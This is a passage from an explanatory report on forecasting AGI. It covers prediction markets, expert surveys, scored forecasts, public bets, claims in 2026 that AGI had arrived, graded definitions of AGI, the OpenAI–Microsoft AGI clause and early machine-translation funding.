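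The question was still open when last checked, and forecasters gave a 25% chance of a date after November 2029. GPT-6 Astra has learned unfamiliar video games about as efficiently as people, so *Montezuma's Revenge* is unlikely to be beyond current systems. The remaining requirement is a single system documented to have done all four tasks to the administrators' satisfaction. Chris Leong pointed out in a post described below that the answer also depends on when such a system is publicly known, which may be well after it exists.

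A second Metaculus question has stricter criteria for general AI, including passing a two-hour Turing test and assembling a model car. In 2022, the median forecast was mid-2057. It moved to October 2031 in 2023 and June 2033 in October 2025, and was November 2030 at the latest count.

Forecasters were also poor at predicting their own forecasts. *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (Tamay, 2020) asked what date for AGI the site's best forecasters would give in July 2022. When the question closed in April 2022, the community expected the answer to be May 2035, but it was June 2030. Forecasters who expect to move to an earlier date within two months should already have done so, so an error this large means that the news of those months surprised them.

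### What surveys of researchers found

Surveys also collect predictions about AI milestones, but without offering prizes or scoring the answers. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 published predictions, going back to 1950, that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. Turing's fifty-year forecast was unusually long, while Simon's deadlines and most forecasts of household robots were shorter.

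Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, found that the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the largest series of surveys. It questioned researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023.

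The central question was when "unaided machines" would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports that the 2023 respondents gave this a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 2022 respondents had put the 50% date at 2060, 13 years later. The wait until the 50% date thus fell from 38 years to 24 in little more than a year. The questions were nearly identical in both surveys, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so wording does not explain the change. The obvious explanation is that ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys.

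Wording made a larger difference within the same survey. When AI Impacts asked some respondents when all occupations would become fully automatable, the forecast reached a 50% chance in 2116, 69 years later than for all tasks. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. The two answers therefore cannot both be right, and each partly reflects how the question was worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this framing effect among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the possibility that people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to work in it. Sandkühler and colleagues did check who replied, and found that most groups responded at similar rates.

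The surveys also gave dates for specific milestones, and some of those dates have passed. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored the 2016 answers in 2023 and found only one error among the milestones expected by then. Respondents had been 90% sure that AI would beat people at the video game *Angry Birds*, and it had not. They had correctly expected AI to be writing high-school history essays. But Asterisk thought this success might have been luck, because researchers in the 2022 survey predicted that some milestones were still years away when machines had arguably already reached them.

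Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that respondents to the 2023 survey gave AI at least a 50% chance of reaching several milestones by 2028. These included building a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tuning a language model, two tasks that coding agents now do.

Forecasts about mathematics were much less accurate. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI solved one in September 2026, about 28 years before that date. The LEAP experts disagreed widely when asked in 2025 about the same kind of milestone. A quarter of them put the chance of a solution by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

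### The olympiad

In November 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano each estimated the chance that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six hard problems for school pupils. Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, expected AI progress to come in sudden jumps. Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, expected it to be gradual and visible in advance. Christiano gave an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

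The IMO Grand Challenge, an existing contest, required the program to be public before the olympiad began. Yudkowsky thought such a rule could make a prediction false even if AI had the ability, so he gave his odds for the ability itself.

In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. By the same reasoning as the odds rule for tests, this result doubles the odds that Yudkowsky's view was the better one (16 ÷ 8 = 2). That is weak evidence, and both men had thought the event unlikely.

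Professional forecasters did no better. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 169 people together for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts in the subjects and others were superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities that each group had given to what then happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
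|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The olympiad surprised both groups most. The tournament is the fairest comparison available between forecasts of a milestone and forecasts of benchmark scores, because the same people made both at the same time. Their forecasts of the milestone were less accurate, though it was only one milestone.

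Across the 38 questions that had come due, on subjects from hydrogen prices to nuclear weapons, individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, so the experts' advantage was specific to AI.

### Scoring forecasts of 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI scored the forecasts from a survey AI Digest ran on AI progress during 2025. Most of the 421 forecasters were early in their careers, and half expected machines that could do every task better than people by 2030. That expectation makes them one of the most bullish groups ever surveyed.

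| Question for the end of 2025 | Score when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
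| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, except the one for hacking, but the other forecasts were less accurate. Forecasters were off by half on revenue and overestimated public concern threefold. OpenAI raised its rating of the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which forecasters had given only a 30% chance. Epoch suggests that the benchmark forecasts were better because people had more data to extrapolate for benchmarks than for effects in the world.

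Longer-range benchmark forecasts also go wrong. The writer Benjamin Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and estimated that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. AI had passed that figure by the end of 2025, and Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that it had reached 94% by September 2026. His forecast was higher than most of the panel's, but lower than the AI Digest group's forecast for the end of 2025.

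Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public consistently underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Forecasters would have done well by assuming that what the companies promised in six months would take six to eighteen. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd overestimated only revenue, predicting $225 billion across the leading companies. He gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

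He blames part of his error on arithmetic. Benchmark scores tend to multiply at first, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. A score that keeps doubling goes from 2% to 64% in five steps, but someone who saw the first step and kept adding two points would predict 12%. He also assumed that the faster progress since 2024 would partly revert to the older pace, and it didn't.

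Other scorecards seem to contradict him. *2025 in AI predictions*, which evaluates public statements each year, found that most statements about 2025 had overestimated AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known forecasts by September, and only the one about olympiad gold had come true. The failures included Hinton's prediction about radiologists, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code.

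The two sets of results differ mainly because the forecasters and their subjects differed. *2025 in AI predictions* acknowledges that people who make striking public predictions expect more from AI than average. Their failed predictions were also mostly about jobs or AI surpassing people in general, while Todd's examples are mostly about benchmarks, mathematics and revenue. A forecaster who posts as Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. This counts as a miss, but AI solved one nine months after the deadline, whereas the median researcher's forecast was 28 years out. Scoring forecasts only as right or wrong hides the difference in size between these errors.

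Milestones have been harder to forecast than benchmark scores. Forecasters put mathematical milestones far too late and the replacement of whole jobs too early. Anyone can extend a benchmark's past scores for a year, but a milestone usually has no score until a machine passes it, so forecasters have to guess how far away it is. The advantage of benchmarks shrinks quickly after the first year, as the FrontierMath forecasts show.

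### Two open bets

In 2002 Ray Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. They registered the bet on the site Long Bets, with $20,000 going to the winner's chosen charity. Their rules are much stricter than those of any test so far. Three judges each interview the computer and three human volunteers by text for two hours apiece, 24 hours in total. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat those of at least two of the people.

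Nobody has run this test yet. The passes at five and fifteen minutes favour Kurzweil, but a judge with two hours can probe memory and consistency much further. Manifold's *AGI When?*, a play-money prediction market, noted when it opened that Metaculus put the chance of a pass before 2030 at about 88%. Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* listed a related market at 52% in November 2025. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) asks about a similar test, with two hours of conversation and with judges and volunteers who are all experts on how AI fails. Its median forecast in October 2025 was May 2029.

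Marcus and Brundage made their bet on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. In outline, the tasks are:

- follow a new film, and answer questions about it without inventing anything
- do the same for a new novel
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
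- write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays worthy of an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
- turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

They left out physical tasks such as cooking in a strange kitchen, so that the result would not depend on robots. A panel of judges will decide, and may count a task as possible even if nobody has attempted it, provided it would take roughly a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. This avoids the problem that has kept the Metaculus question open. Some tailoring to each task is allowed, but ten separate systems are not.

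Brundage has bet $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. At face value, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average (20,000 ÷ 22,000). Both have promised to donate their stakes whatever happens, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. Marcus says the odds reflect Brundage's confidence, not his own.

If each task had an independent 80% chance, AI would have a 68% chance of doing at least eight, well below 91%. The odds also depend on which tasks AI is likely to fail. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two, so AI must manage at least one of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks even if it does all the others. Judges are most likely to disagree about these three.

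*2025 in AI predictions* judged that AI could perhaps do the reading task by the end of 2025, and that Marcus had been right to predict that no system would do more than four of the tasks. Since then AI has formalised very long proofs and learned unfamiliar games, both of which help Brundage. The mathematics task is still hard because an amendment requires success on all 20 test papers. A system that got each paper right 97% of the time would get all 20 right only 54% of the time. For the Nobel task, the judges would have to decide whether the proofs of 2026 count as scientific discoveries, and whether AI produced each one with little enough human help.

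### Short and long timelines

Researchers with short "timelines", meaning they expect AGI or something like it soon, have often cited Metaculus. In *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, Leong (2023) reported that the forecast date for weak AGI was little more than two years away. That forecast was about tests involving a conversation, pronouns, a school exam and a video game. Leong asked whether it might be the "fire alarm" for AGI, the public signal that Yudkowsky had said would never come. A commenter instead predicted no AGI within ten years and an AI bubble in the next few. New Savanna mocked the fire alarm reading in a title about the end of the world.

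People who expected AGI to take a long time could cite a 2022 forecasting tournament, in which superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. Metaculus forecasters at the time expected weakly general AI in 2028. These forecasts do not conflict, because a system could pass the four tests in the Metaculus question without convincing Bostrom that it was AGI. People who cited one forecast against the other were therefore arguing partly about definitions.

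Results so far have done little to settle disagreements about AI timelines and risk. In Epoch's analysis, forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, accuracy on short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Epoch also quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who observed that models become impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but useful at the slower rate people with long timelines predict. The main exception is revenue, which grew faster than even the bullish forecasters expected.

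Some forecasters with short timelines now use a different milestone. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The most bullish of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, had previously given it an even chance before 2029. They changed their dates after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. The milestone is closer to what worries them than a video game is, but it is much harder to observe, because outsiders would have to infer which of two laboratories a company would prefer when it is unlikely to run either.

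## Claims that AGI has arrived, and the money tied to them

Forecasters disagree about when AGI will arrive partly because they disagree about what it is. In September 2026 two of the best-known people in the industry said it was already here, and neither named a test. Until a few months earlier, such a statement could have started a process that ended some of Microsoft's rights in OpenAI's technology.

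### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." Bauschard (2026) notes in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that Brockman otherwise suggested only that it was not unreasonable to think the era had begun, and that people might one day look back on Astra as its start. Bauschard compares this to dating the smartphone era from the first smartphone. Nobody can check such a claim when it is made, because it depends on what happens afterwards. Brockman was more direct in an interview quoted by the AGI Society, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

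When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally announcing AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a spiritual idea connected with the company's mission, according to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Shortly before, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an extremely vague term, according to 吴's *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026). The Next Web (2026) noted that OpenAI's official launch posts listed benchmark results and did not mention AGI.

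Three days later, Jensen Huang posted without hedging that AGI had arrived. He had said much the same in March on Lex Fridman's podcast, where he defined AGI as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion. In August, he called the milestone senseless on a call with investors, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. His September post did not mention the $1 billion definition (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*), and it credited the Nvidia chips used to train Astra. His interest in selling chips does not make him wrong, but a reader can't tell which standard he thought Astra had met.

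The claim is unproven by his March standard. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra could in theory build a billion-dollar company, but that this remained hypothetical until someone did it with an AI model or an AI did it alone. The evidence from smaller businesses is discouraging. An AI running a San Francisco shop fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too readily and lost $62,000 in its first four months, according to Huxiu.

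### How Astra compared with the proposed tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed over the years. The direct evidence came from benchmarks. Astra had nearly saturated ARC-AGI-3 in one of two set-ups, and OpenAI had published these results among others:

| Benchmark | What it covers | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
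| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work on a computer's command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Office workflows | 41.4% |

The society's only evidence on Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test came from earlier GPT models. That evidence is of limited help, because GPT-4.5 needed a persona prompt to pass the imitation game and almost any large neural network would satisfy the Lovelace test.

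The Navier–Stokes proof was mainly evidence about the stronger, unreleased model that had found it. Astra had not been directly evaluated on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. It also has no body, so it could attempt classic tests such as the coffee test and the robot college student test only by controlling a robot.

吴 concludes from the scores that Astra approaches or exceeds people when the rules are clear and someone can verify the answer, but often fails when the work is long and the goal vague. That fits what Epoch found with its own staff's work. But the percentages alone are weaker support than they look, because the benchmarks differ in difficulty. Without human scores on the same tasks there is no common scale, and 41% on one benchmark may reflect more skill than 73% on another.

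According to Huxiu, Astra could work independently for about 12 hours if it only had to succeed half the time, but for only 70 minutes if it had to succeed 80% of the time. An employer who wanted 80% reliability would therefore have to check its work about ten times as often as the 12-hour figure suggests.

Huxiu also argues that the disagreement proves AGI has not arrived, because nobody would dispute it if a machine had reached AGI. But people can agree on what a machine can do and still disagree about whether it counts as AGI. Much of the disagreement over Astra is of this kind, since both sides accept the benchmark results.

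### Marcus's reply and the market's

Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a blog post from a consultancy, quotes him saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus also called the post "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat" and asked whether Huang had a financial reason for the claim. He then pointed to the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, a bet neither side had yet won.

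Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts by helping to write *A Definition of AGI*, which sets the standard at the abilities of a well-educated adult, and then shifting the debate to ten tasks that look more like superintelligence. Forrester is right that the tasks demand far more than the definition does, since almost no well-educated adult could write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar or a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. But Marcus and Brundage agreed on the tasks in December 2024, ten months before the definition came out and more than a year before Astra, so Marcus did not invent them to avoid conceding.

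Investors reacted mainly to Astra's effect on particular companies. When American markets opened on 8 September, after a long weekend, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15%. SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, rose 2%, and Nvidia fell 2%. Luria's explanation was about competition, not AGI. He said the companies most dependent on OpenAI had gained because it had the best model again, for the first time in about a year.

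Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that if investors expected AI to make the economy grow much faster, this would show up in real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, and that share prices are the wrong place to look. Investors who expected to be richer later would demand a higher return for lending money now, so real rates should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Growth of 10% a year would imply real rates near 10%.

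Rates that high could push Nvidia's shares down even if its profits rose. A dollar of profit ten years from now is worth about 78 cents today at a real rate of 2.5%, but 39 cents at 10%. Real rates had risen three to four points since 2021, when they were below zero, but they were still far short of what Halperin's rule would require.

Bond prices reflect investors' expectations about growth, however, and a machine could match people at most intellectual work for years before growth changed much. Investors can also be wrong, just as superforecasters consistently underestimated AI progress.

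### Who moved the goalposts

The dispute between Forrester and Marcus is part of a much older one. In *Machines Who Think* (1979), the historian Pamela McCorduck wrote that each time a computer did something new, such as playing good checkers, critics said that this was not really thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed up this response by defining intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. This pattern is called the AI effect, and people who think AGI has already arrived believe it explains why others disagree.

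Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in a 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema* that AGI had already arrived, because the language models of the time could discuss any topic, work in many languages and do tasks that nobody had trained them to do. They compared the models, which had many flaws, to ENIAC, the similarly flawed 1945 machine that we now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer. They attributed people's reluctance to call the models AGI partly to attachment to rival theories of intelligence and to the idea that humans are special.

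In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas explains why he thinks language was decisive. A chess engine trains on one task and learns only that task. Predicting the next word in a text is also one task, but doing it well requires knowledge of whatever the text is about. He therefore separates how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but could barely put a sentence together.

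Four academics at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, updated the argument in a comment in *Nature* in early 2026. (Leon Bergen is a different person from Benjamin Bergen, who ran the Turing tests.) They argued that general intelligence does not require perfection or mastery of every subject, which no person has, or a humanlike mind. We judge other people to be generally intelligent from what they say and do, and they thought current models qualified on the same kind of evidence.

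Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro published a reply in *Nature*. The longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that claims that AGI has arrived confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world, and that flexibility has always been central to the idea of general intelligence. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, had given a broader explanation in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). People assume that success on a narrow task is a first step towards general intelligence, and that whatever is hard for us must be hard for machines. Both assumptions have repeatedly failed, and on her account scientists ought to give up a test after learning this.

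The example of chess supports Mitchell's view. Hofstadter did change his mind about chess after Deep Blue won, but by then he had learned that a machine could beat the world champion and do nothing else.

The Loebner Prize is a better example of moved goalposts. Its organisers began to require a robot body when no program had passed and no experiment had shown that a mind needs one. They made the grand prize harder to win because they disliked how contestants were approaching it.

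The people who rejected the Turing test were mostly not the people who had believed in it. French, and Hayes and Ford, objected to it in the 1990s, decades before any machine passed. ARC Prize likewise warned from the start that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI. People who accuse critics of moving the goalposts often treat them as a single group that changed its mind, when usually one group set the test and another had always doubted it.

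Critics could dismiss chess programs for being unable to do anything else, but Astra can usually do other tasks, so they need a different objection to language models. Two researchers who had promoted AGI when the term was new gave Musser their objections. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than people from much less than the whole internet. Ben Goertzel, who uses Astra, says it only does what he could do himself, but faster, and lacks a creative spark.

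Bach's standard would exclude a machine that did every job in the world but had learned inefficiently, so it measures how a system became intelligent more than what it can do. Goertzel's standard is hard to reconcile with the mathematics of that autumn, at least if the question is about AI as a whole and not Astra alone. The objection from flexibility holds up best, because Astra's abilities did fall sharply when the work was less tidy or had to be more reliable. But this is a difference of degree, and the gap has been closing, so supporters of the objection should be able to say what score would satisfy them. Marcus has already set out his terms in a bet with a deadline and a list of criteria.

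Supporters of AI have also changed the standard for AGI, but they have lowered it. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that AGI used to include physical work, such as making coffee or fixing a car, and that most people in the field adopted narrower definitions when robotics fell behind. OpenAI's descriptions have also become less demanding. In 2019 OpenAI wrote that an AGI would master more fields than any one human, each to the level of a world expert, like a tool combining the skills of "Curie, Turing, and Bach". In 2026 its president called AGI a spiritual concept.

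Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think both sides are arguing about the wrong thing. Their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone* contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first test clearly changed the world. They argue that no level of AI ability will have such an immediate effect, because businesses take years to change how they work. A company's declaration of AGI would therefore not help businesses or governments decide what to do next. 吴 cites a similar view from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who expects AGI to merge into existing growth so smoothly that nobody will be able to identify a turning point afterwards.

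Events after September's claims fit their argument about the economy, but that argument assumes that the effects of AI have to pass through many businesses. A single laboratory can refute a computer science hypothesis, or a single attacker can break into a network, without waiting for anyone else to reorganise. Such abilities could matter as soon as they appeared, whether or not anyone called the system AGI.

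### Grades instead of a line

One way out of the dispute is to replace the yes-or-no question with a scale. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, who include Shane Legg, treats performance and generality as separate. Performance has five levels above "no AI", defined by comparison with people who have the relevant skill:

| Level | Performance | Narrow example, 2023 | General example, 2023 |
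|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

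Agüera y Arcas and his critics could both be right about 2023 on this scale, because chatbots then were general but only at the lowest level. Forrester also graded Astra, describing it in a headline as AGI but "barely competent".

A system reaches a general level when it performs at that level on most of a wide range of intellectual tasks, including learning new skills. This prevents great strength in some areas from hiding weakness in others. Suppose a system is at the 99th percentile on 49% of tasks and at the 10th percentile on the rest. Its average is above the median, at about the 54th percentile, but it is not a competent AGI because it falls below the median on most tasks. The result still depends on which tasks are included. Morris and colleagues did not supply a list, so anyone applying the rule has to choose the tasks, as with Nilsson's employment test.

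*A Definition of AGI*, by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, does specify the tasks. It uses ten broad abilities from a theory of human intelligence that psychologists developed from a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a well-educated adult would score 100.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
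| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on the spot | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The individual scores are more useful than the total. GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4 at learning something in one conversation and remembering it in the next. A machine could reach 90 points with that score still at zero, but few people would call it nearly complete if it forgot each day's work as soon as the day ended. The weakness seems to have lasted, since Huxiu reports that Astra invented its own notation to work out unfamiliar games but could not carry it over to later tasks.

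Equal weights are convenient but arbitrary, as the researchers recognise. Doubling the weight of long-term memory storage, and shrinking the others to match, would lower GPT-5's total from 57 to about 51 without any change in the model. Graded definitions make disagreements easier to locate, because people can argue about a particular row or weight. But a contract also needs a threshold that triggers its terms, which graded definitions do not supply.

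### The AGI clause

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI planned to pay for its research by licensing "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) explains that under a clause in the companies' agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI was achieved. According to heise online's *General artificial intelligence*, the clause was meant to stop Microsoft from misusing AGI.

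The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Lopatto and Field (2026), reporting from the trial, found that it defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter. The two companies therefore had to agree on how to measure "most economically valuable work", a question that researchers could not settle. OpenAI stood to gain from an early date for AGI, because it would recover its rights, while Microsoft stood to gain from a late one.

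The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that a 2023 agreement had added a financial condition, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in all. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this condition as an addition to the definition about outperforming humans, while heise online presents it as the whole test. Either way, the threshold was far off, since OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

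A profit figure is easier to check than whether a system can do "most economically valuable work", but it measures something else. An AI could match people at every task and still earn little if rivals sold equivalent systems cheaply. A product that did only one thing, such as showing advertisements, could earn $100 billion without being general. The reported wording also required only that a system be able to generate the profits, so the companies could still have disagreed about whether a system that had not yet earned them qualified.

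The amount owed to Microsoft could also change. California Insider's trial coverage describes a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that set a target return of $92 billion on the company's $13 billion investment. From 2025, the target would grow with inflation and by a further 20% a year until OpenAI met it. Four such increases would take it to about $191 billion even without inflation. If the profit test for AGI followed that target, which the reports do not establish, the profit required would have risen every year.

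OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried it might declare AGI too early. Windows Central mentions unconfirmed claims that OpenAI had considered doing so on the basis of a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer, which would have let it cut ties with Microsoft. The claims illustrate the danger of letting one party to a contract decide whether a vague condition has been met.

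The two companies revised the agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and Microsoft's stake became about 27%, worth some $135 billion. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Six months later OpenAI (2026) announced another revision, which removed the need for a panel:

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
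| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Selling access to OpenAI's models through other cloud companies | Not until AGI, with some exceptions | Allowed |
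| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a fixed total |

*OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft were 20% of revenue. For every $10 billion of yearly revenue that the arrangement covered, a verdict one year earlier that AGI had arrived would have saved OpenAI $2 billion. The panel would have had to decide without an agreed test for AGI, knowing that its decision would move billions of dollars from one company to the other.

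In February 2026 the two companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had still not changed. The April announcement said that payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, both took this to mean that the clause was no longer in effect. Brockman's answer in September confirmed that reading.

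Both companies said they ended the clause for simplicity and certainty, and neither has cited the vagueness of AGI. Another likely reason is OpenAI's large deal with Amazon, a rival cloud company, which Microsoft had hinted it might dispute. By the time of the September claims, OpenAI could not escape any obligation to Microsoft by declaring AGI, which weakens one suspicion about those claims, but it could still benefit from the publicity. 吴 argues that announcing AGI has become a way to attract capital. This is plausible, although a better model explains CoreWeave's rise equally well.

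### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Governments have also funded AI because of milestones, and have stopped when expected milestones did not arrive. In January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, suggested that machines might be translating in important fields within three to five years. American agencies wanted to read Soviet science, and they spent about $20 million on machine translation over the following decade.

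Real texts proved far harder than the chosen sentences. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had once worked full-time on machine translation, argued that fully automatic translation of high quality was impossible. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," about a child who finds his toy box. A translator has to know that boxes do not fit inside writing pens to see that "pen" means an enclosure. Levesque tested the same kind of knowledge fifty years later, when he asked whether the trophy or the suitcase was too large.

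The agencies then set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. In 1966 the committee concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". US federal support for the field shrank to very little for more than a decade.

The link between the committee's advice and the cuts is well documented, since the agencies it advised were the funders. The evidence that missed forecasts caused the cuts is weaker. Much of ALPAC's case was economic. Human translators were cheaper than the machines and were not in short supply, so even a system that met Dostert's date might have been poor value. Funding had also begun to fall earlier, when Georgetown lost its main support in 1963. ALPAC also recommended continued support for linguistics and for tools to help translators, but the agencies largely neglected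 this advice.

Its pessimism did not hold for long either, and usefulness proved as hard to define as intelligence. In 1970 the US Air Force began using Systran, a descendant of the Georgetown work, to translate Russian. The output was rough, but analysts could use it to decide which documents deserved a proper translation.

### The Lighthill report

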